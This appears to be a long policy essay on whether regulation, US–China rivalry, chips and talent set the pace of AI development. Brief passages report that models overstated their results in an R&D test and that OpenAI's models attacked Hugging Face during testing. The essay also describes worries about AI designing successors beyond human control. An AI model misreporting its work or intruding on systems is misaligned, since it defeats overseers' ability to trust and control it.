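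The patents also came from the United States patent office, where American companies file more of their inventions than European ones do. And Yoon and colleagues misread some of their own statistics by treating logarithmic estimates as percentages. The estimate of −0.108 means a fall of 10.2%, not 10.8%. That error is harmless, but the same mistake leads them to report that EU countries with low scores for "indulgence", a measure of how freely a culture lets people enjoy themselves, produced about 103% fewer AI patents, which is impossible. The correct figure would be 64%.

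*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, examines why the United States spends a larger share of its GDP on research than the EU does. The gap grew from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023. Tomić and Dragičević used data on 33 countries to estimate how much of the gap each of six factors explains.

| Factor | Share of the gap | 95% confidence interval |
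|---|---|---|
| Divided capital markets | 51% | 43% to 59% |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% | 40% to 57% |
| Public spending on research | 34% | 26% to 42% |
| Less venture capital | 12% | 6% to 18% |
| Less integrated markets | 8% | 2% to 14% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% | −4% to 10% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. Regulation could easily account for none of the gap and, on this estimate, is very unlikely to account for most of it.

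But "regulation" in the table is an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that rates how much a government restricts competition across the whole economy. It wasn't designed to measure privacy or AI law. The method also treats Europe's lack of high-tech industries as a separate cause. If strict rules are one reason Europe has so few of them, that effect would appear in the second row of the table instead of the last. So the 2% is decent evidence against blaming regulation in general for Europe's low research spending, but very weak evidence about AI.

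Tomić and Dragičević also report that AI patents grew by 98% in the EU and 79% in the United States when they compared 2016–2020 with 2021. The EU's AI Act was only a proposal in 2021, so the comparison can't measure the Act's effect. They used patents filed at the European Patent Office, which probably makes European companies look stronger, just as Yoon's use of American data does for American ones.

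Tomić and Dragičević's result for privacy technology needs the same caution. After the GDPR, European patents in that field grew by 23% and American ones by 47%. When the two researchers counted only "high quality" patents, the European ones grew faster. But they identified quality mainly by whether people from several countries had worked on a patent. That test favors Europe, because a team from Lyon, Turin and Munich would pass it while an equally good team from Boston, Austin and Seattle would not.

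### National AI plans and riskier projects

Governments also try to steer AI research with money and plans. In *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues studied what inventors in 42 countries did after their governments adopted their first national AI policies. They called a patent novel if no other patent filed that year closely resembled it.

After a policy began, the share of novel patents rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 11%. The total number of patents fell by about 9%, compared with countries that had no policy yet. Novel patents were about 30% more likely than others never to be cited, but roughly twice as likely to be among the top 0.1%. Eight years after a policy began, patents in the top 1% had become more common, although the total number had not recovered. A government that judged such a policy after three years would probably conclude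 that it had failed.

Most of these policies offered grants, computing power or training. Policies that set legal or ethical standards had a different result, with fewer patents and fewer novel ones. This is the closest thing in the literature to direct evidence that AI rules reduce breakthroughs, but it is weak. Most of the countries that relied on standards were European, so the effect of the standards is hard to separate from other differences between Europe and elsewhere. The data also end in 2019, when most AI standards were voluntary guidelines, which seem unlikely to have done so much harm. Liu and colleagues suspect that too much guidance restricts inventors' freedom to explore, but they say this needs more research.

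### Uncertainty about the rules

Some researchers think not knowing the rules does more harm than the rules themselves. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, call this one of the most consistent findings in an otherwise mixed literature. They cite a study of medical devices in which the first company to introduce a new kind of device spent about a third longer getting American approval than the companies that followed. The delay shrank when regulators published clear guidance.

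An example shows why uncertainty about rules causes delay. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a new AI service that will earn $130 million if the coming rules are light and $80 million if they are strict, and each is equally likely. Investing now brings an average profit of $5 million. If the company waits a year to see the rules, it can then choose to invest only if they are light, which raises the average profit to $15 million, so it waits. If it had known from the start that the service would earn $105 million, which is the average of the two outcomes, it would have invested at once.

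Rivalry makes waiting less valuable. If there is more than a two in three chance that a competitor will take the market during that year, waiting is worth less than $5 million and the company should go ahead. Uncertainty about rules is therefore likely to delay a hospital supplier more than it delays a frontier company with close rivals.

Regulators in Britain and the EU have applied almost the same law at different speeds. According to *AI at Risk in the EU*, Britain, which kept the GDPR's main provisions after leaving the EU, quickly decided that Meta could train AI models on its users' public posts. In the EU, a board of national regulators took months to issue an opinion, which each country then had to interpret. Meta could train on other data in the meantime, so the wait kept it from using one source of data but didn't stop its research.

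### Why Europe has so few frontier companies

The EU has the strictest general AI law of any large economy and about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its best-known AI developer, Mistral in Paris, is far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. The law came too late to explain this gap. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began a year later, when the American lead was already well established.

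The GDPR is old enough to have played a part. But it also binds American companies that serve Europeans, and countries with lighter rules on AI haven't done much better. Britain has no general AI law, and Japan has allowed companies to train models on copyrighted works with few restrictions since 2019. Neither country has an independent frontier company, and Britain's best candidate, DeepMind, belongs to Google.

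Money is a better explanation. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to Stanford University's AI Index. A European start-up that needs billions of dollars for chips usually has to find American investors or an American buyer. It also sells into 27 countries with different languages and legal systems, while an American competitor starts with one large market.

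Expensive energy matters too. Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the European Commission found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. That is a good reason to build data centres elsewhere, but it explains less well why Europe lacks frontier companies, since a company in Paris can train its models on chips in Texas or Norway.

Some of these problems also come from rules, so people who blame regulation have a fair point. Capital markets are divided partly because each country has its own laws on bankruptcy, tax and shares, and slow permits delay power lines. More than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies call regulation and paperwork their greatest challenge, according to *GDPR and Home Bias*, a study of how the privacy law affected investment between Europe and the United States. But the remedy for 27 bankruptcy laws is a single European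 law, not fewer rules about AI.

It is hard to establish whether Europe's inventors are leaving. Tomić and Dragičević compared where AI inventors live with where the companies that own their patents are based. In 2022, inventors in the United States produced about 98 patents for EU companies, while inventors in the EU produced about 77 for American ones. They conclude that the brain drain runs from the United States to the EU. But someone who moves from Munich to San Francisco and joins OpenAI counts as an American inventor at an American company, so the method can't detect the moves that worry European governments.

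The EU has delayed part of the AI Act. Its strictest duties, for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU adopted an amending law in July 2026. The delay mainly helps companies that use AI in sensitive decisions. It does little for anyone who wants to train a frontier model in Europe, because the duties cover particular uses, not general research.

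### China's rules on chatbots

China is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that AI advances fastest where rules are lightest. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on political content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 generative AI services. Yet Chinese laboratories follow the American leaders most closely, well ahead of laboratories in countries that require no such approval.

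The rules delayed products. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the government approved it. The wait for approval held up the release more than the research, since Baidu's researchers could keep improving the model in the meantime.

Chinese officials also tried to avoid restricting research. The first draft of their rules, in April 2023, would have made companies guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. The final version required only effective steps to improve the data, and it exempted organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. China's rules on how to build a chatbot are therefore fairly light, although it strictly regulates what a chatbot may tell people.

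This makes China weaker evidence for strict regulation than it first appears. It shows that a country can control AI products tightly and still do excellent research, but not that Chinese laboratories would have done as well under strict limits on training. They might also have done better with no rules, although their shortage of advanced chips has probably held them back far more than registration.

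### California and the fight over state laws

When California debated SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. SB 53 became law instead, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stayed. This is a weak test of whether regulation drives companies away, because SB 53 requires little beyond disclosure and a company that moved to Texas would still want to sell to Californians. Nobody knows what the companies would have done under SB 1047.

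The federal government has tried to stop states from passing such laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in the summer of 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against "burdensome" state laws. According to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, the order set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, told officials to review them, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that keep them.

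An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute for a state law to conflict with. New York's governor still signed the state's frontier AI law within days of the order, and Illinois later passed its own. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state laws, but the draft bill Newsweek described had not been formally introduced at the time of its report, so the state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them.

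Supporters of a single national rule reasonably point out that a start-up with ten employees can't afford to follow 50 different laws. But that is a better argument for replacing state laws than for cancelling them without a replacement. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that the order may itself discourage innovation, because companies must now guess which laws will survive. A company may waste money building a compliance system for a law that a court later strikes down, or risk a fine by not building one.

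The essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that dropping safety rules to win the AI race is self-defeating. It argues that no country can keep a lead long enough to justify the risk, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. It adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that unsafe AI would weaken the country that built it.

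The point about short leads is persuasive if AI keeps spreading as it has. It would fail if the first company to automate its own research pulled away from everyone else. The essay also leaves open whether deregulation would bring advanced AI sooner. If the United States and China both abandoned rules that slow research, advanced AI could arrive sooner even though neither country gained on the other.

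### Rules on products and rules on research

Most of this evidence concerns rules on selling things, hiring people or handling personal data, and very little concerns rules on research. The AI laws now in force mostly do not cover research.

| Rule | What it mainly covers | What it asks of research and training |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data | A legal basis for training on personal data |
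| EU AI Act | AI on the market or in use | Exempts most research before release; makers of general-purpose models must document their training |
| China's 2023 rules | Generative AI offered to the public | Exempts work that stays in-house |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Published safety plans and incident reports, but no permission to train |

A rule on products can still slow research indirectly, by reducing the income that pays for chips, but the effect is usually small. If a company earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe and launches a model there six months late, it loses at most a tenth of a year's revenue. Dario Amodei's proposal to let the government block the release of dangerous models could cost a company much more, but the company could still use a blocked model for its own research.

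If a rule required approval before each large training run, the waits would add up, as they do for a researcher who needs approval for every experiment, unless the regulator could review the next run while the current one was under way. The rule's design could matter as much as its strictness, but economists have no data on either because no government has tried such a rule on AI.

Such a rule could also move the work, but only to a country with enough chips and skilled researchers to do it. For frontier training, that mostly means the United States and China. If only one of them adopted the rule, the other would gain ground. The first advanced AI would then arrive later only if the country that slowed down would otherwise have built it first. If both adopted the rule, companies would have few other places to move the work.

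## What sets the pace of AI now: states, companies, chips or people?

Companies pay for most frontier AI development. Most of the developers are American or Chinese, which makes rivalry between the two countries a plausible reason for AI's fast pace, but governments spend far less than companies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for this year. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The years differ, and other agencies buy AI too, but a request ten times as large would still be less than 3% of what the four companies plan to spend.

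China's government plays a bigger part. It has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest between the two countries. Chinese developers still have much less to spend than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the best known, had raised about $2 billion by this year, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

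### How much speed would go with the rivalry

American companies have plenty of reasons to hurry even without competition from China. When OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT, managers at Google declared a "code red", the *New York Times* reported. In the spring of 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories. Frontier companies compete for the same customers, engineers and investors, and one that launches late mostly loses business to other American companies.

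Rushing can also cause delays. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so it might have progressed just as fast at a steadier pace. This is plausible, though some of those setbacks might have happened at any speed.

Nobody has measured how much of the spending depends on fear of China, but it is possible to work out roughly what losing some of it would do. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. If research speed rises with compute raised to a fixed power, those two figures put the power at about 0.51. Cutting compute then has these effects:

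| Share of compute that disappears with the rivalry | Fall in research speed | Time needed for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 12.7 months |
| 25% | 14% | 13.9 months |
| 50% | 30% | 17.1 months |

The first two rows seem more realistic than the third, given how much companies would spend to beat each other anyway. Even their figures may be too high, because chip factories are busy, and if some buyers dropped out, the rest could get more chips at lower prices.

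The table covers only money, but the rivalry also affects which laws governments pass and who may buy chips. Without the rivalry, the United States might regulate its companies more strictly, which would slow them down. But it would also have less reason to keep chips from Chinese companies, and more chips would speed those companies up.

### How the race story spread in Washington

Transformer, an AI news site, traces the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used this fear to seek government funding and argue against restrictions. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim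 was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Afterwards, the belief spread among officials that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate the others for good.

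The Trump administration still treated AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. Several of its advisers doubt that AGI is near, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China could help America win. Nvidia cited the race to argue for looser export controls, and Anthropic cited it to argue for tighter ones.

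Transformer's account may be biased too. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which, when it was called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. The site discloses this and criticises people on both sides of the export control debate. A company's financial interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false.

Talk of a race with China seems to have done more to prevent rules than to raise money. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the campaign website against California's SB 1047, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

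At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the contest has delayed an international framework for AI safety.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Experts have read the same Chinese documents and reached opposite conclusions. The main document is the AI+ plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Transformer notes that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a useful general-purpose technology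 and are not aiming for AGI.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) disagrees. It notes that local governments, including Beijing's, have had AGI programmes since 2020, and argues that the AI+ plan turns AGI-linked targets into national policy. According to the paper, China's leaders want both frontier breakthroughs and wide use of AI, and think each helps the other.

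Part of the disagreement may come from translation. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and doesn't suggest a machine that immediately changes history. An official who supports it could mean better software for factories. The government's handling of chips is better evidence of its aims than the wording of its plans, and Transformer reports no concerted effort to centralize control of China's compute. A state in a hurry to build AGI would probably want that control, since China's companies are short of chips and the supply is split among them.

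In its August report, CNAS tested four interpretations of China's behaviour and concluded that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. It found that AGI was becoming a higher priority in Beijing, though it might never become the main one.

Some Chinese companies are keener on AGI than their government is. In September, *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) collected the views of a dozen specialists. It describes a leaked transcript of a May investors' meeting at which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, showed that he was devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories take AGI more seriously than most people believe. But he also said that they see themselves as fast followers,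 who can build on what American companies work out about safety and security.

A fast follower adds little to the chance of an early breakthrough, because it waits for somebody else to make one. In the race models, a second project brings a breakthrough forward most when it tries a different approach. Some prominent Chinese scientists favour one. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks a truly general AI needs a body so that it can learn from the physical world. If he is right, China's strength in robotics could bring AGI sooner than American companies would alone. For now, China's best-known laboratories mostly build the same kind of language models as American ones.

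American companies' fear of China can affect them even if it is exaggerated, as the supposed missile gap affected Kennedy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the United States and China each have a reason to keep going as long as the other does, but he doubts that the first to reach superintelligence could permanently subdue its rival.

### Whether compute decides the contest

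Anthropic's *2028* argues that compute matters more than anything else. According to the paper, China has excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but too few chips to use them fully. Better methods can't make up for the shortage, it argues, because finding them also takes chips. More chips lead to better methods, which make each chip more useful. *2028* predicts that this feedback will strengthen as AI takes over more of the research.

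Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, overseas rentals and distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its recommendations, which would weaken its Chinese competitors.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He noted that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected AI smarter than nearly all humans by 2026 or 2027, whereas the paper's forecast is for transformative AI by 2028. Ding has worked on AI policy since 2017 and says people have told him ever since that AGI is two years away.

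Ding's main objection is to Anthropic's claim that an army could put a new AI ability into the field within weeks. He studied how more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies spread and found that they took decades. Electricity changed armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and supply. He also rejects the choice between American leadership and a world of authoritarian AI, because American and Chinese technologies are mixed together. The American search company Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers a Chinese model.

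These are strong objections to the claim that a lead of a few months would settle the balance of power, but they don't refute the claim that a chip shortage holds Chinese laboratories back. Ding's complaint that the dates keep being pushed back has held up less well than his other points, given how fast AI has improved since he made it in May. One reader commented at the time that Ding hardly considered whether AI could speed up its own development.

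The paper is also mostly about who is ahead. Its two scenarios differ in how soon China catches up, and the United States reaches the frontier first in both. The paper's only argument about speed is that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without careful testing, and therefore sooner.

### What export controls have done to China

The clearest sign of China's shortage is the data center campus that Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips, has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the campus's computing power from satellite photographs. They counted the rooftop cooling units and, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, calculated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They then used Huawei's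 sales over time to estimate which chips the buildings contained.

Three of the buildings were already running. Cottier and Bye estimate that these hold the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The researchers found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

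China has enough electricity for much larger sites, but Huawei's chip production is far behind Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, a quarter of Nvidia's total, and that its best chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's. Huawei would therefore produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Export controls are a large part of the reason. They keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and without those machines Huawei's manufacturer can't fit as many transistors on a chip.

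China as a whole is less far behind than Huawei, because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, while Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at about seven to one in *America and China*, an article in Freedom Frequency. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, thinks smuggling has been enormous. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts, over five times the capacity of the four buildings at Horinger.

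Their evidence includes trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because Taiwan lists the first country a server is shipped to, while China lists the country where it was made. The figures also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server, so many probably contain AI chips.

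The United States has both eased and tightened its limits on China's access to American chips. President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful version of the H100, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). Then, on November 19, the Commerce Department issued a rule that stops Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres. The rule could hurt those developers, because Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly been training their best models that way in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, projects how large the American advantage will be under different policies.

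| US policy | Advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud firms | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforces strict limits on rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement would leave the United States with the same advantage in 2030 if China's factories do well as looser rules would if those factories do badly. Rhodium thinks an outcome in between is most likely, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and keeps changing its mind.

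Despite the shortage, China's models are not far behind America's. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as a possible gap. With a seventh or a ninth of the compute, China might be expected to lag further, so its researchers must be getting a lot out of each chip or a lot of help from American models, and probably both.

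Export controls may even bring the first advanced AI slightly sooner. TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, so one that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba may go to OpenAI instead, which would help the country in the lead a little.

### Homemade chips and cheaper methods

Opponents of export controls, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the controls give China a strong reason to stop depending on American technology. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* describes the same incentive for China to build a complete chip industry at home and get more from each chip. An analyst interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School thinks the controls have slowed China's leading laboratories but may harm American interests in the long run.

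Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and did not expect imports to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Evidence from chip manufacturing so far supports Anthropic's view. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, and don't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

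The long-run harm from the controls matters more the later AGI arrives. If it comes in 2028, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in 2035 will be too late to affect the outcome. If AGI is ten years away, the controls may create a competitor that later controls can't restrain, which is why Ding opposes basing policy on short timelines.

The claim about more efficient methods has better support. In written testimony, Chan lists several ways Chinese laboratories have saved computation and memory. Many of their models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, so they have much of a large model's ability but need less computation. DeepSeek changed attention, the transformer's central technique, to reduce the computation needed for long documents, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, adopted the idea. Moonshot found a different way to save memory, and its design can process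 up to a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once.

Because DeepSeek and Moonshot published these designs, American companies can use them too, on far more chips. Rivalry has plausibly helped the frontier only in this way, with the United States making chips scarce in China and so encouraging people there to invent methods that save computation everywhere. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves, so the effect may not last.

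### What copying does to a lead

Distillation has helped Chinese developers make up for their lack of chips. It saves them much of the work of creating good training data, including the trial and error by which the leader learned what good data looks like. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill models at scale, and it quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut. CNAS says the laboratories could not have progressed as quickly by other means.

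Ding replies that Anthropic is a poor judge of other people's copying because it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. He also cites researcher Nathan Lambert's warning that overly broad action against distillation could harm American developers. Neither point casts doubt on how useful distillation is to a follower.

Distillation limits how long a lead can last. Suppose a company uses a new model privately for *p* months before selling access to it, and a follower needs *q* months to copy what it can do. The lead is then about

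*p* + *q* months

however many years of research went into the model. With three months of private use and four of copying, it is seven months. A leader can lengthen it by selling later, which costs it revenue, or by catching the copiers, which makes *q* longer. The follower still needs chips to train its copy, so export controls lengthen *q* as well.

The formula assumes that the follower only copies, and so never gets ahead. A laboratory that starts from a distilled model and adds good ideas of its own could overtake the leader, and it would have saved years of work.

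A shorter lead could make the leader invest less. If a model earns $1 billion a month until somebody matches it, copying that cuts the lead from 24 months to 7 reduces those earnings from $24 billion to $7 billion, and some expensive projects stop being worthwhile. But a company that has lost most of its lead has to release its next model sooner to keep its customers. The race models differ on which effect is stronger, and no study has measured either in AI. American spending has kept growing while distillation was common, which suggests that copying hasn't discouraged the leaders much so far. Theft would be worse for them, because someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities at once.

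### Where the researchers are

China trains more of the world's AI researchers than any other country, but many of them have worked in the United States. The best-known count comes from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank, which tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its latest edition uses papers from 2022, which predate ChatGPT.

| Share of leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
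|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The American share was higher among the authors MacroPolo ranked in the top 2%, of whom 57% worked in the United States in 2022 and 12% in China. But conference papers have become a less reliable guide because frontier companies now publish little of their most valuable research.

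DeepSeek shows that a Chinese laboratory can do excellent work with researchers it recruits in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of them had returned to China.

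Researchers who settle in the United States tend to stay. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one when the Carnegie Endowment followed up in late 2025. Wang thinks Chinese researchers still come for the higher salaries, the talented colleagues and the much larger supply of compute. Chips therefore help the United States attract researchers, which makes it hard to say how much of the American lead comes from chips and how much from researchers.

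The American government has made it harder to move to America. In May 2025 it said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some students from China, including those in critical fields, although President Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The number of new international students at American universities fell by 17% that autumn, according to the Institute of International Education. China, meanwhile, introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers in October.

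A frontier company that pays its best researchers millions of dollars can easily afford the fee, but a university or a small start-up may decide not to hire the candidate. The losses will therefore probably appear slowly, as fewer students come, finish their doctorates and join American laboratories. China has also been keeping people in. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

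These restrictions probably delay the first advanced AI a little, because they keep researchers away from the leading laboratories, which have the most chips. But if AGI is only a year or two away, most of the students who didn't come would have arrived too late to help.

### When AI does the research

The supply of researchers matters less if AI can do their work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models and measures a share of the work, not of the progress.

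A simple calculation shows how far automating part of the work can speed up the whole. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. With *s* at 26%, that is 1.35 times. It rises to 2 times when *s* is 50% and 10 times when *s* is 90%, so most of the gain comes near the end, when people are holding up only a few remaining steps. The true effect in August could have been larger than 1.35, since AI also helps people with the work they lead, or smaller, since experiments take time whoever designs them.

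The remaining steps may be the hardest. In October, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

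The two findings are compatible, because a model can do much of a company's research by carrying out well-understood projects while people still supply most of the new ideas. For the moment, this makes the best human researchers more valuable, since each of them can have many more ideas tested. People whose main skill is carrying out somebody else's plan become less valuable, and a shortage of them matters less to a country than it did a year ago.

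Progress therefore still depends on human talent, but on a shrinking number of people. Epoch AI tested invention on only one problem, and the models it tested without prior knowledge are no longer the best available. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a reason to expect a different result from the next such test.

If AI could do all the research, the number of researchers a country had would depend on how many chips it had to run them. Universities, visas and pleasant cities would then have little effect on the pace of discovery. Clusters would matter much less too, since copies of a model can share what they learn without living near each other. The United States, with about nine times China's compute, could run about nine times as many AI researchers of equal ability. Because many would duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments to finish, American research would be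 only about three times as fast, by the rule derived from Parrack's figures and if each country pooled its chips. Even if China stole the best American model, it would still be at that disadvantage, because it would have far fewer chips on which to run copies.

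## Can a few companies be inspected or slowed while the rivalry lasts?

If a small industry is easy to oversee, we would expect the leading AI companies to be able to agree on limits and let somebody check that they keep to them. If fear of a rival state keeps everyone racing, we would expect the companies to fail to do this, or their governments to refuse to help. The second half of 2026 tested both predictions, because people who run these companies began asking publicly for slower progress, or at least for the means to slow it.

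### A statement signed by competitors

On July 28, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were especially worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them.

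They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party, but didn't want a pause.

The statement came out within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, so a small field can evidently organise itself quickly. But signing required little of the companies, since they could support work on these tools and still train at full speed until the tools existed.

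Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. If a company can miss what its own models are doing, an inspector who relies on its records may miss it too.

### Models that Washington held back

The US government had already restrained two of these companies. Nolan reports that earlier that summer Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

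These are the clearest cases in 2026 of a government holding back frontier companies, and they happened during the rivalry with China. Officials had only two companies to deal with. The rivalry may even have helped the officials, because governments use export controls largely to keep technology from foreign adversaries.

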